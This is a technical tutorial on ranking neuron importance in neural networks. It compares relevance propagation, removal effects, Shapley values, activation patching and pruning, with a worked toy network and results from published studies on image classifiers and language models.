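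Inactive neurons are harder to identify in models with gated activation functions, where each neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. Either sum can be negative, and two negative sums give a positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights promote the word "again". Its strongest activations made sense only when both sums were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens. In those cases, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one. Although this is one neuron chosen as an illustration, it would be a mistake to treat a negative pre-activation in such a model as "off".

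## Checking the ranking by removing neurons

We can test a relevance ranking by replacing neurons' activations and running the later layers again. Each replacement takes a forward pass, so in a large network it makes sense to test only the top and bottom of the ranking.

### The procedure

1. Fix the input, the output to measure and the replacement value. The difference between the top two logits is a good output because it shows how close each removal comes to changing the decision.
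2. Rank the active neurons of one layer by their relevance for that same output, keeping the signs.
3. Replace the top neurons one at a time, recompute every later layer, and record the logit difference and the predicted class. Do the same for the most negative neurons, whose removal should raise the difference.
4. Replace the top neurons together, in groups of increasing size.
5. Repeat step 4 with random groups of the same sizes, and again with groups of the most active neurons.
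6. Plot the logit difference against the number of neurons removed. This is the deletion curve, and a good ranking makes it fall quickly. For the insertion curve, start with the whole layer replaced and restore the neurons in order of rank. This curve should rise quickly.

The random groups should contain only active neurons. Setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so random groups drawn from the whole layer have little effect, and even a poor ranking of the active neurons would beat them.

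The example network is small enough to list every result. The table shows the logits when only some of h1, h2 and h3 keep their activations and the others are at zero. (h4 is at zero anyway.)

| Neurons left working | zA | zB | zA − zB |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| h2 | −4 | 4 | −8 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1, h2 | −4 | 9 | −13 |
| h1, h3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| h2, h3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
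| h1, h2, h3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Removing h1 or h3 alone changes the decision to class B, and removing h2 makes the network favour A more strongly. The deletion and insertion curves also come from this table. Every deletion curve starts at 1 and ends at 0, and every insertion curve does the reverse, so only the two middle points differ:

| Ranking | 1 removed | 2 removed | 1 restored | 2 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
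| Relevance for zA − zB (h3, h1, h2) | −13 | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| Relevance for zA (h1, h3, h2) | −2 | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| Activation (h3, h1, h2) | −13 | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| Random, average of all orders | −3.67 | −4 | −4 | −3.67 |

The ranking for zA puts h1 first, but removing h1 lowers the difference between zA and zB by less than a random removal does on average. This is because h1 also supports B, so removing it lowers both zA and zB. The ranking is still correct for zA alone.

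Ranking neurons by activation does as well here as ranking them by relevance. This is a coincidence of having only three neurons, since activation can't show that h2 counts against A. In a real layer, matching curves for the two rankings would suggest that the relevance scores add little to a list of the most active neurons.

The deletion curve rises at the end because a layer with all its neurons removed gives both classes a score of zero. By the late part of such a curve, the network is broken. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random was enough to ruin its accuracy, and about 20% was enough for SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier. The first few removals therefore provide most of the useful information.

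### Three scores for the same neurons

For the logit zA, the three measures of contribution give different answers:

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP-0) | 8 | −6 | 3 | 5 |
| Removal effect | 6 | −3 | 9 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 4 | −3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Relevance keeps every gate as it was on the original run, while removal lets the gates change. Removing h1 takes 4 away from g1's pre-activation of 3, but g1's activation can only fall by 3, to zero, so zA falls by 6 instead of 8. Removing h2 raises g1 by 1, which adds 2 to zA, and lowers g2 from 1 to 0, which adds another 1. Relevance counts 4 for the change in g2, as if g2 could fall to −3. Removing h3 lowers zA by more than h3's relevance, because it also switches on g3, which lowers zA by another 6.

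The removal effects sum to 12, although zA is 5. They don't have to sum to zA, since each is measured with all the other neurons present. Removing h1 and h3 together lowers zA by 9, the same as removing h3 alone, because without h3, h1 adds 6 points through g1 and subtracts 6 through g3.

The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging. Suppose we start with every neuron at zero and restore them one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes, over all possible orders. For h3 there are six orders:

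| Order | Change in zA when h3 returns |
|---|---|
| h3, h1, h2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| h2, h3, h1 | −1 − (−4) = 3 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 5 − (−4) = 9 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 5 − (−4) = 9 |

The changes sum to 27, so their average is 27/6 = 4.5. The removal effect is the change of 9 in the orders where h3 comes last. When h3 comes first, it adds nothing because it only inhibits neurons that are still off.

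Ghorbani and Zou chose this measure because it is the only way of dividing up a score that meets a short list of conditions. A neuron that never changes the score gets zero, and two neurons interchangeable in every combination get equal values. The values for a sum of two scores must also equal the sum of the separate values, so we can get the Shapley values for zA − zB by subtraction. Subtracting the class B values of 4.5, 2 and −2.5 from the class A values gives −0.5, −5.5 and 7.

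The Shapley value of −0.5 for h1 is surprising, because removing h1 from the full network changes the answer from A to B. But h1 favours A only when h3 is present to keep g3 off. Without h3, restoring h1 favours B, and the average over all combinations is slightly negative. The removal effect seems the better measure for explaining this classification, while the Shapley value is more useful when neurons can replace each other.

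Shapley values also depend on which neurons take part. If all seven hidden neurons take part, instead of just one layer, the values for zA are

h1: 2.33, h2: −1.67, h3: 3, h4: 0

g1: 3.33, g2: −1, g3: −1

These values also sum to 5. The inactive neuron g3 now has a negative value because it switches on in combinations that include h1 but not h3. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* proves that an inactive neuron's Shapley value is zero, but the proof considers only combinations of neurons within one layer, with zero as the baseline.

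### Neuron Shapley in a large network

Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values for Inception-v3's filters by sampling. They put the filters in a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much the network's accuracy changes at each step. A filter's score is the average change from removing it, over many such orders. The score therefore measures the filter's contribution to accuracy on many images, not to the classification of a single image.

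Two shortcuts make this practical. The first stops each removal order once accuracy falls below a set floor, since further removals from a broken network reveal almost nothing. The second tracks confidence limits for each filter and keeps sampling only those whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, the second shortcut needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the full one.

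The calculation still requires a lot of computing. For Inception-v3, it ran for 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. It used 3,000 random orders and usually stopped before removing 1,500 filters. That is at most about 4.5 million evaluations on batches of 128 images, although the paper gives a figure ten times larger. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Neuron Shapley scores lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing after Ghorbani and Zou removed 30 filters, or about twice as many when they chose the filters by conductance. For a single class, "carousel", accuracy was 20% after removing 10 filters chosen by Neuron Shapley and 64% after removing 10 chosen by conductance.

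The comparison gives Neuron Shapley an advantage because its scores come from removing filters using the same replacement values as the test. Its scores also drew on 25,000 images, while the overall conductance scores came from only 100. Still, the difference from removing random filters is so large that the top of the ranking must contain filters the network needs.

A different score gives a different ranking. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that attackers exploit when they make tiny changes to an image to force a wrong answer. They scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy. Removing the top 16 filters cut the success of the original attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. (A new attack designed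 for the modified network could still succeed.)

### What to put in a neuron's place

The replacement value can completely change the result. Here are the removal effects on zA for the input (1, 2), with the mean taken over that input and (2, 1):

| Replacement | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean over both inputs | −4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Activation on (2, 1) | −5 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

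h3 has the largest effect in the first row and none in the others, because its activation is 3 on both inputs. The effects of h1 and h2 change sign because both neurons are less active on (1, 2) than on (2, 1).

If x1 and x2 can't be negative, h3 is always at least half of h1, so setting h3 to zero while h1 is 2 creates a state that no input produces. Some of h3's 9 points may only show how the network behaves outside its normal range.

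*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* defends setting removed neurons to zero on the grounds that an inactive ReLU represents a missing feature, whereas a black pixel doesn't necessarily mean that something is absent from an image. That argument is convincing for neurons that are often off, but weaker for a neuron like h3, which is on for almost every input.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean avoids such extreme states, but it hides neurons that output the same value on every input. The network depends on h3 for its answer, yet replacing h3 with its mean makes it look irrelevant. For some purposes that is the right result, because h3 acts like a constant here and doesn't help distinguish the two inputs. The mean may also be a value the neuron never outputs. A neuron that outputs 10 on one image in ten and zero on the rest has a mean of 1, so replacing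 its zero with the mean leaves it slightly active.

Replacing a neuron's activation with one from another input at least uses a value the neuron really produces. The effect then describes the difference between the two inputs, and it can change a lot with the choice of the second. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model using replacement activations from 15 other prompts. They found that the replacements removed a layer's direct contribution on average, but individual results varied so much that they recommend a fairly large sample.

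For a single classification, zero is a reasonable first choice of replacement value for neurons that are often off, with the mean activation as a check. To explain why the network chose class A over class B, it is better to use activations from several inputs that the network classifies as B.

### Why preserving the output is not enough

Another way to look for important neurons is to remove as many as possible without changing the output, then treat those that remain as the explanation. In the example network, we can keep only h1 and g1, and zB is still 4. But we can also keep only h2 and g2, which raises g2 from 1 to 4 and again gives zB = 4. These two pathways have no hidden neurons in common. The second reproduces B's full score, even though g2 supplied only one of its four points in the original run.

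Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. The pruning objective they studied looks for a mask m, with a 1 for each neuron to keep and a 0 for each neuron to remove, that minimises

L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most κ neurons kept

Here Φ(x) is the original output, Φ(x; m ⊙ a) is the output with the mask applied, and L measures the difference between them. The objective does not require the neurons the mask keeps to have been active on the original run.

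They wrote a deliberately perverse algorithm to exploit this. At each step, it estimates the effect of removing each neuron as |a_j · ∂Φ/∂a_j|, the size of that neuron's LRP-0 relevance, and removes the neuron with the smallest effect, skipping any that are at zero. Removing active neurons can switch on inactive ones, which may end up in the final pathway.

In a test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, the algorithm kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been inactive on the original image. The algorithm was designed to find bad solutions, so this figure proves that they exist but doesn't measure how often ordinary pruning finds them.

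Distillation guided routing, other researchers' method for finding critical pathways, gives better evidence about that. It replaces the mask's zeros and ones with adjustable multipliers and penalises large multipliers. When every multiplier started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When the multipliers started at random values, the selected pathway differed much more from the original active one. The preserved output alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

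Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution instead. One version uses the same |a_j · ∂Φ/∂a_j| but calculates it once, on the intact network. The other averages the gradient over 50 steps from zero to the neuron's activation. Both multiply by the activation, so neither can select an inactive neuron. A score of 0% against 69% or 8% therefore doesn't show that the selected neurons were the right ones.

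They therefore also generated images that maximised the output while the network could use only the selected pathway. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of the neurons kept, the contribution-based pathways produced images of figs. The pruned pathways produced something like noise, except those from distillation guided routing with multipliers starting at 1. This evidence is persuasive for the images shown, but it relies on people judging pictures.

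The result also explains why an insertion curve isn't sufficient by itself, because a group of neurons that can rebuild a score may not be the group that produced it. It helps to check whether removing the group from the full network lowers the score, and how many of the restored neurons and the neurons they feed were active on the original run.

### Backups and compensation

Removing neurons one at a time can miss a group of important neurons if each can substitute for the others. The backup neurons u and v from the earlier sections are the simplest case. Removing either one alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1.

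Training affects how common such backups are. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switched off half of its filters during training to discourage reliance on any one of them. The Shapley values moved closer to zero, and removing almost half of the filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little harm. But removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed the network's performance.

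In language models, later layers may also compensate for a removal. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect on the most likely next word, then replaced one attention layer, which moves information between words, and measured again. In their examples, the direct effect of a later attention layer grew substantially. Some late layers that normally lower the likely word's score also lowered it less.

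For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because removal also deprives later layers of information. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain this compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same thing for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the later layers have repaired 0.3.

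They found self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as special test sentences. It was rarely complete and varied widely from word to word, even for a single head. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original contribution, so removing a head that had helped raised the correct word's logit. No simple correction factor would turn such removal effects back into direct contributions.

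Some of this repair needs no backup components at all. Transformers add up the outputs of their components and divide the sum by a factor S, which is proportional to its overall size. This step is layer normalisation. Removing a component often shrinks the sum, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If D is the change in the head's direct effect, and nothing else changes, the change in the logit is

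(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale makes the drop less than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They checked one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the words where it contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, S was larger than S′ for 91% of those words. This rose to 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. Replacing the output with zero can therefore be especially misleading in these models.

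A plain ReLU classifier doesn't have this rescaling, even with batch normalisation, because the normalisation constants are fixed after training. Removing neurons can still open and close gates, and one neuron can still compensate for the loss of another, but we can't infer how much self-repair to expect in such a classifier from the amount seen in language models.

In either kind of network, the remedy is to remove neurons in groups. Testing every pair is feasible for a short list, since 20 neurons make 190 pairs. If removing a pair has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the neurons are probably backups for each other. If the effect is much smaller than the sum, as for h1 and h3, one neuron's effect may depend on the other's presence.

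### Predicting interventions in language models

If backward scores could predict removal effects accurately, most of these tests would be unnecessary. The best recent evidence on this comes from language models, where researchers often replace activations with those from a second prompt. They call this activation patching. Attribution patching estimates its result without running the patched model, by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient:

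estimated change = (a′_j − a_j) · ∂z/∂a_j

In the example network, taking the activations from (2, 1) gives estimated changes in zA of +8, −6, 0 and +2 for h1 to h4. The actual changes are +5, −6, 0 and +2. The estimate is wrong only for h1, because raising it from 2 to 4 switches on g3.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in this formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

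They tested it on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. They measured the difference between the names' logits. For 100 pairs of prompts, they calculated the correlation between each estimate and the actual effect of patching. Only the MLP layers contain neurons in the sense used here, and the residual stream is the running total of all the layers' outputs. These are the results for four of the eight models, rounded to two decimals, where AP stands for attribution patching.

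| Model | MLP: AP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the exception being the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. RelP's results were clearly weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so how well the method scales is uncertain.

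The figures are for whole layer outputs at each word, not for single neurons, and they cover only one task. A few components with very large effects can also dominate this kind of correlation, so a value of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the smaller components are in the right order.

We can learn very little about ReLU classifiers from these results. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the weighted sums. In a plain ReLU network, LRP-0's coefficient is the gradient, so relevance patching and attribution patching would give identical estimates. The improvement must come from the special rules for layer normalisation, smooth activation functions and the multiplications in some models. Those rules treat part of each operation as a constant during the backward pass.

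In a later study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the single neurons that let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others, using the logit difference between the singular and plural forms.

Their tests resemble single points on the insertion and deletion curves. To measure faithfulness, they keep a chosen set of neurons C, replace all the other neurons with their means, and calculate

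faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every neuron replaced. Completeness is the same fraction when they replace the chosen set and keep everything else. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

A faithfulness above 1 is also a failure. In the example network, with zero as the replacement, keeping only h1 and h3 gives zA − zB = 4. Faithfulness is 4/1 = 4 because the set leaves out h2, which opposed A. A set of supporting neurons can favor class A by a wide margin and still explain the original score poorly.

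With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well and took ten backward passes instead of one. The attention layers weren't among the candidates in this test and kept working normally, so the 200 neurons are not a complete account of how the model chooses a verb.

Earlier studies had often treated each number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron, although each one is a mixture of many neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, before the outgoing weights combine them, and the resulting sets were about 100 times smaller. This difference in definition may explain why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a similar behaviour in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model.

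Arora and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations directly. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In a set of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

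The hand-picking means the Dallas example is not a fully blind test, but the interventions support the claim that these neurons affect the answer. RelP's advantage was less clear on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP layers, where its average error was 0.08, the same as the best gradient method, compared with 0.74 for a random choice. All the models in these two studies have attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions, so the ablation results for Inception-v3, SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are closer to the case of a ReLU classifier.

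### When the ranking fails the test

Reducing a neuron's activation by a tenth, instead of removing the neuron, can show whether a disagreement between relevance and removal comes from the calculation or from the network. Unless a gate flips, the output should fall by exactly a tenth of the neuron's LRP-0 relevance. In the example, zA falls by 0.8 for h1, rises by 0.6 for h2 and falls by 0.3 for h3. If these small changes don't match the relevances, the software is probably using a different rule or output. If they match but full removal doesn't, gates are flipping as the activation falls further, and relevance can't be expected to predict the effect of removal.

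If removing the top neurons lowers the predicted class's logit but not its lead, the problem is probably the target used for the ranking. This happens with neurons that support several classes at once. Ranking the neurons again by their relevance for the logit difference usually helps, as it did when h3 moved ahead of h1.

When a neuron has zero relevance but its removal changes the decision, the first thing to check is whether the propagation rule was z+ or a similar one. If the rule was LRP-0, the neuron may be keeping others inactive, and RevealCancel or the removal effects should show some or all of its contribution. If many neurons in an early layer have large relevances and small removal effects, near-cancellations are a more likely cause, and a moderate γ may give a better ranking.

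A neuron's measured effect can depend heavily on the baseline value that replaces its activation. For h3, the effect is 9 with zero and 0 with the mean, which suggests that the network needs h3 but that h3 behaves the same way on most inputs. Reporting either number alone would be misleading.

If removing any one neuron has almost no effect, the groups are probably too small, since other neurons may compensate for the missing one. Removing the top 5, 10 and 20 neurons together should reveal any such backups. If removing random groups does as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones, either the ranking is no good or the groups are so large that any removal breaks the network. Testing smaller groups will show which, because with a useful ranking, removing the top neurons should do more damage than removing random ones before the network collapses.

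## From one input to a whole class

A ranking that passes the removal tests still describes only one input. To claim that a neuron matters for class A in general, we have to score it on many inputs and combine the results. How we combine them can change whether the neuron appears to matter.

### Averages and counts

Let R_j(x_i) be the relevance of neuron j on input x_i, with n inputs in all. Some simple summaries are

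- mean signed relevance, (1/n) Σ_i R_j(x_i)
- mean absolute relevance, (1/n) Σ_i |R_j(x_i)|
- top-k frequency, the fraction of inputs on which neuron j has positive relevance and ranks among the top k.

In the example network, h2's effect on class B depends on whether g2 is on. LRP-0 gives h2 a relevance of +3 for class B on the input (1, 2), where g2 is on, and −3 on the input (3, 10), where g2 is off.

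| Neuron | Relevance for zB on (1, 2) | On (3, 10) | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Top-two frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 2 of 2 |
| h2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| h3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 of 2 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The signed mean is the same for h2 as for h4, which was inactive on both inputs. The absolute mean of 3 ranks h2 second, but it would also be 3 if h2 had supported class B both times. The top-two frequency shows that h2 was a leading supporter once, but it would be the same if h2's relevance on the other input were 0 or −100.

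Signed means conserve relevance, since they sum to 6.5, the average of the two logits, 4 and 9. A good compromise is to average the positive and negative relevances separately, which gives +1.5 and −1.5 for h2. The signed mean is the sum of these two numbers, and the absolute mean is the sum of their absolute values.

Neither mean shows how evenly a neuron's relevance is spread across images. A neuron with a relevance of 100 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest has the same means as a neuron with a relevance of 1 on every image. The top-k frequency can distinguish the two neurons, although a neuron that always ranks eleventh has a top-ten frequency of zero.

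h2's relevance changed sign because a gate changed, so it can help to group inputs by their gates before averaging. Venter grouped the images of each class by which neurons in a layer were active (*Interpreting deep neural networks with sample sets*, 2022). "Core nodes" are active in all of a class's groups, and "variation nodes" only in some. On MNIST, LRP heatmaps for whole groups were very similar to those for single images.

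The example network chooses class A whenever x1 is positive and x2 is more than 1.5 times x1. On those inputs, g1 is a core node, but g2 is a variation node because it turns off once x2 reaches three times x1. h2's relevance for class B has a constant sign among the inputs where g2 is on, and also among those where it is off.

### Which inputs to include

A claim about class A can be about the inputs labelled A or the inputs the network assigns to A. To explain what the network treats as class A, we should use every input it assigns to A, including its mistakes. To explain how it recognises real examples of A, we should use only those it classifies correctly. Averaging the mistakes separately is useful in either case, since a neuron that ranks high only on mistakes may be causing them.

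Averaging a neuron's relevance over inputs from different classes can give the wrong sign for one class. In the example network, h1's relevance for zA − zB is positive on every input assigned to A, such as (1, 2), where it is +4. On (2, 1), a class B input, g3 is on and h1's relevance is −8. The average of the two is −2, which wrongly suggests that h1 lowers zA − zB on inputs assigned to A. Inputs from other classes are still useful as a separate comparison, because a neuron that scores just as high on them is not specific to class A.

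The mix of inputs also affects a ranking over all classes. If nine tenths of the images show dogs, the overall average will mostly reflect dogs. Averaging within each class first, and then across classes, gives every class the same weight. The overall average is better for estimating how much a neuron matters on data with that same mix.

### Scores from different inputs and layers

Relevances on (3, 10) are larger partly because the input is larger. In a network without biases, doubling an input doubles every LRP-0 relevance, so inputs with large values can dominate an average.

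One remedy is to divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer. For class B that sum is 10 on (1, 2) and 15 on (3, 10). The two scores for h2 become +0.3 and −0.2, and their mean is +0.05 instead of zero. Dividing by the logit is riskier, because the logit may be negative or close to zero. Both methods give a weak classification as much weight as a strong one, so it makes sense to check whether the top neurons stay the same without normalisation.

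Scores are harder to compare across layers. For the input (1, 2), the absolute relevances for class A sum to 7 in the last hidden layer and 17 in the layer before it, because the earlier layer has more cancellation. Raw scores would favour the earlier layer. Dividing by each layer's absolute total removes this advantage, but neurons in a wide layer still tend to have smaller shares than neurons in a narrow one. Ranking neurons within their own layer avoids both problems.

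Xiong and colleagues normalise the signed relevances in each layer to sum to 1. They show why with a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs in sequence, of which only the 80th determines the class. The 80th input got the highest score with normalisation, but without it the scores of the earliest inputs exploded.

The failure is partly due to their use of the αβ rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which can make the total relevance grow by half at every step back through the network.

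### Does the ranking hold on new data?

To test whether a ranking of neurons holds across a class, we can split the class's inputs in half, rank the neurons on each half, and compare the rankings. The overlap between the two top-ten lists is often more useful than a correlation over the whole layer, where many neurons may have scores near zero. We can then remove one half's top neurons from the network and measure the effect on the other half's inputs.

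If a neuron's relevance has a standard deviation of s across inputs, its mean over n inputs has a standard error of about s/√n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many inputs.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) includes a check of this kind for the attention heads of BERT, an early language model. Roughly the same heads had large scores on one dataset as on another. Using scores from 200 held-out examples to choose which heads to remove worked much better than ranking heads by differences in accuracy, and about as well as using a Taylor estimate.

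### Pruning as a test

Pruning tests the bottom of a ranking. If the neurons with the lowest average relevance matter least, removing them should barely change the network's accuracy. Even if accuracy holds, this is little evidence about whether the neurons at the top are in the right order.

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, applied this idea to four kinds of image classifier. Their method scores every filter on a set of reference images, removes the lowest-scoring group, optionally retrains the network, and repeats. The scores come from the z+ rule, summed over each filter's positions. They compared this ranking with rankings based on weight size, gradients, and a first-order Taylor estimate of how removing a unit would change the training loss.

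They report that relevance did at least as well as the other rankings with retraining, and clearly better without it. The result without retraining is stronger evidence about the ranking, because retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice.

In pruning, z+ outperformed the Taylor estimate, which multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the loss and so closely resembles LRP-0 with the loss as the output. This is some evidence against preferring LRP-0 for ranking neurons. Yeom and colleagues argue that z+ scores change less abruptly than gradient-based ones when the reference images change slightly. But pruning only requires finding units that are safe to remove, so it doesn't test whether a method can distinguish units that support a class from units that oppose it.

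However, z+ gives h3 zero relevance on every input, so h3 would be one of the first neurons removed. Without h3, the example network assigns every input with a positive x1 to class B.

Pruning also changes the scores of the neurons that remain. Removing h3 lowers the LRP-0 relevance of h1 for class A on (1, 2) from 8 to 2, because g3 is now on. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for computing relevance only once. Yeom and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by rescoring the units in each round.

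More recent results are mixed. In *Extending Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks using Semiring Annotations*, Groudiev, Saha and Maniu (2025) pruned the first layer of an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They averaged each neuron's relevance for the correct class over training images, then removed the neurons whose averages were closest to zero. On test images, this worked slightly better than removing the neurons with the smallest weights. Two coarser versions of LRP, which only record whether each contribution passes a threshold, did much worse.

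The method averaged each neuron's relevances across inputs before taking absolute values, so a neuron with relevances of +3 and −3 would score zero and be among the first removed. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat, and averaging the absolute values instead would be an easy test.

On VGG-16 the result was nearly the opposite, and ranking by weight size did better than ranking by relevance. Groudiev and colleagues computed relevance on one photograph of a castle and tested the pruned network on about 500 others. They suggest that their method may need better thresholds for such networks. But ordinary LRP has no thresholds, so a more likely problem is that one photograph can't represent all castles.

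It is also unclear whether to rank all neurons together or layer by layer. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) notes that early work used relevance to guide pruning across the whole network and that pruning by layer has received less attention. It describes research in which moderate pruning made explanations clearer, while heavy pruning harmed both explanations and accuracy.

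### What a high-ranking neuron responds to

A ranking identifies neurons but doesn't show what they detect. Achtibat and colleagues proposed concept relevance propagation (CRP) in 2023 to fill this gap. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a class and find the hidden neurons with the highest relevance for it.
2. For each of these neurons, find the inputs in a dataset on which its relevance for the class is highest.
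3. For each neuron, run the backward pass again from the class. At the neuron's layer, set the relevance of all the other neurons to zero, then continue down to the input.

The last step produces a heatmap of the evidence that reached the class through that neuron. For class A and the input (1, 2), LRP-0 gives

| Through | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| g2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
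| Both | +3 | +2 | +5 |

The ordinary explanation is the bottom row, which shows only that both inputs supported class A. The rows above it show that x2 did so entirely through g2. Since g2 counts against A, x2 must have supported A by suppressing g2.

The second step, called relevance maximisation, replaces the usual practice of looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most. A neuron may respond strongly to something that has no bearing on the class, and choosing examples by relevance leaves those cases out. But it can also leave out important ones, as h3 shows:

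| Input | Activation of h3 | Relevance for zA | Removal effect on zA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 10) | 13 | 0 | 30 |

Choosing an example by h3's activation gives (3, 10), and choosing by its relevance gives (2, 1). Class A's score is most dependent on h3 at (3, 10), where h3 keeps both g2 and g3 off, but LRP-0 assigns h3 no relevance for this. Examples chosen by relevance therefore show what a neuron contributes by passing a signal forward better than they show what it prevents.

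### Neurons that act together in VGG16

Xiong and colleagues extended this approach from one neuron to sets of neurons in different layers. They used joint relevance, which sums the relevance of all walks that pass through every chosen set. They tested it on a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, with the z+ rule in the convolutional layers, a separate rule for the input, and the ε rule elsewhere.

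In the first experiment, each set was one channel, meaning all the neurons of one filter. The experiment paired channels from layers 26 and 28 to find the pair with the highest joint relevance for the correct class. The heatmap for the top pair focused on the head or eye in a photograph of a bird, the fins in a picture of whales, and the body in a picture of a tench, a kind of fish. The ordinary LRP heatmaps did not single out these parts.

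Picking the most relevant channel in one layer and then its most relevant partner in the other would take less computation. Xiong and colleagues note that this often misses the best pair, because a channel's high total relevance can be spread across many weaker partners.

Many channels in VGG16 are highly correlated, so the second experiment used larger sets. At each position in a layer, the activations of all the channels form a vector. K-means clustering sorted these vectors into eight groups in the last layer of the network's first block and eight in the last layer of its fifth, giving 64 pairs of groups. For a photograph of two goldfish, the most relevant pair highlighted the body of one fish, and the third most relevant highlighted the body of the other. The fifth highlighted the upper fish's tail and fins, but the second and fourth highlighted the background.

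They then removed the sets and calculated the joint contribution, the part of the effect that depends on both sets. The table gives its correlation with four scores, averaged over 100 random ImageNet images.

| Score | Channel pairs | Cluster pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of the separate relevances | 0.001 | 0.332 |
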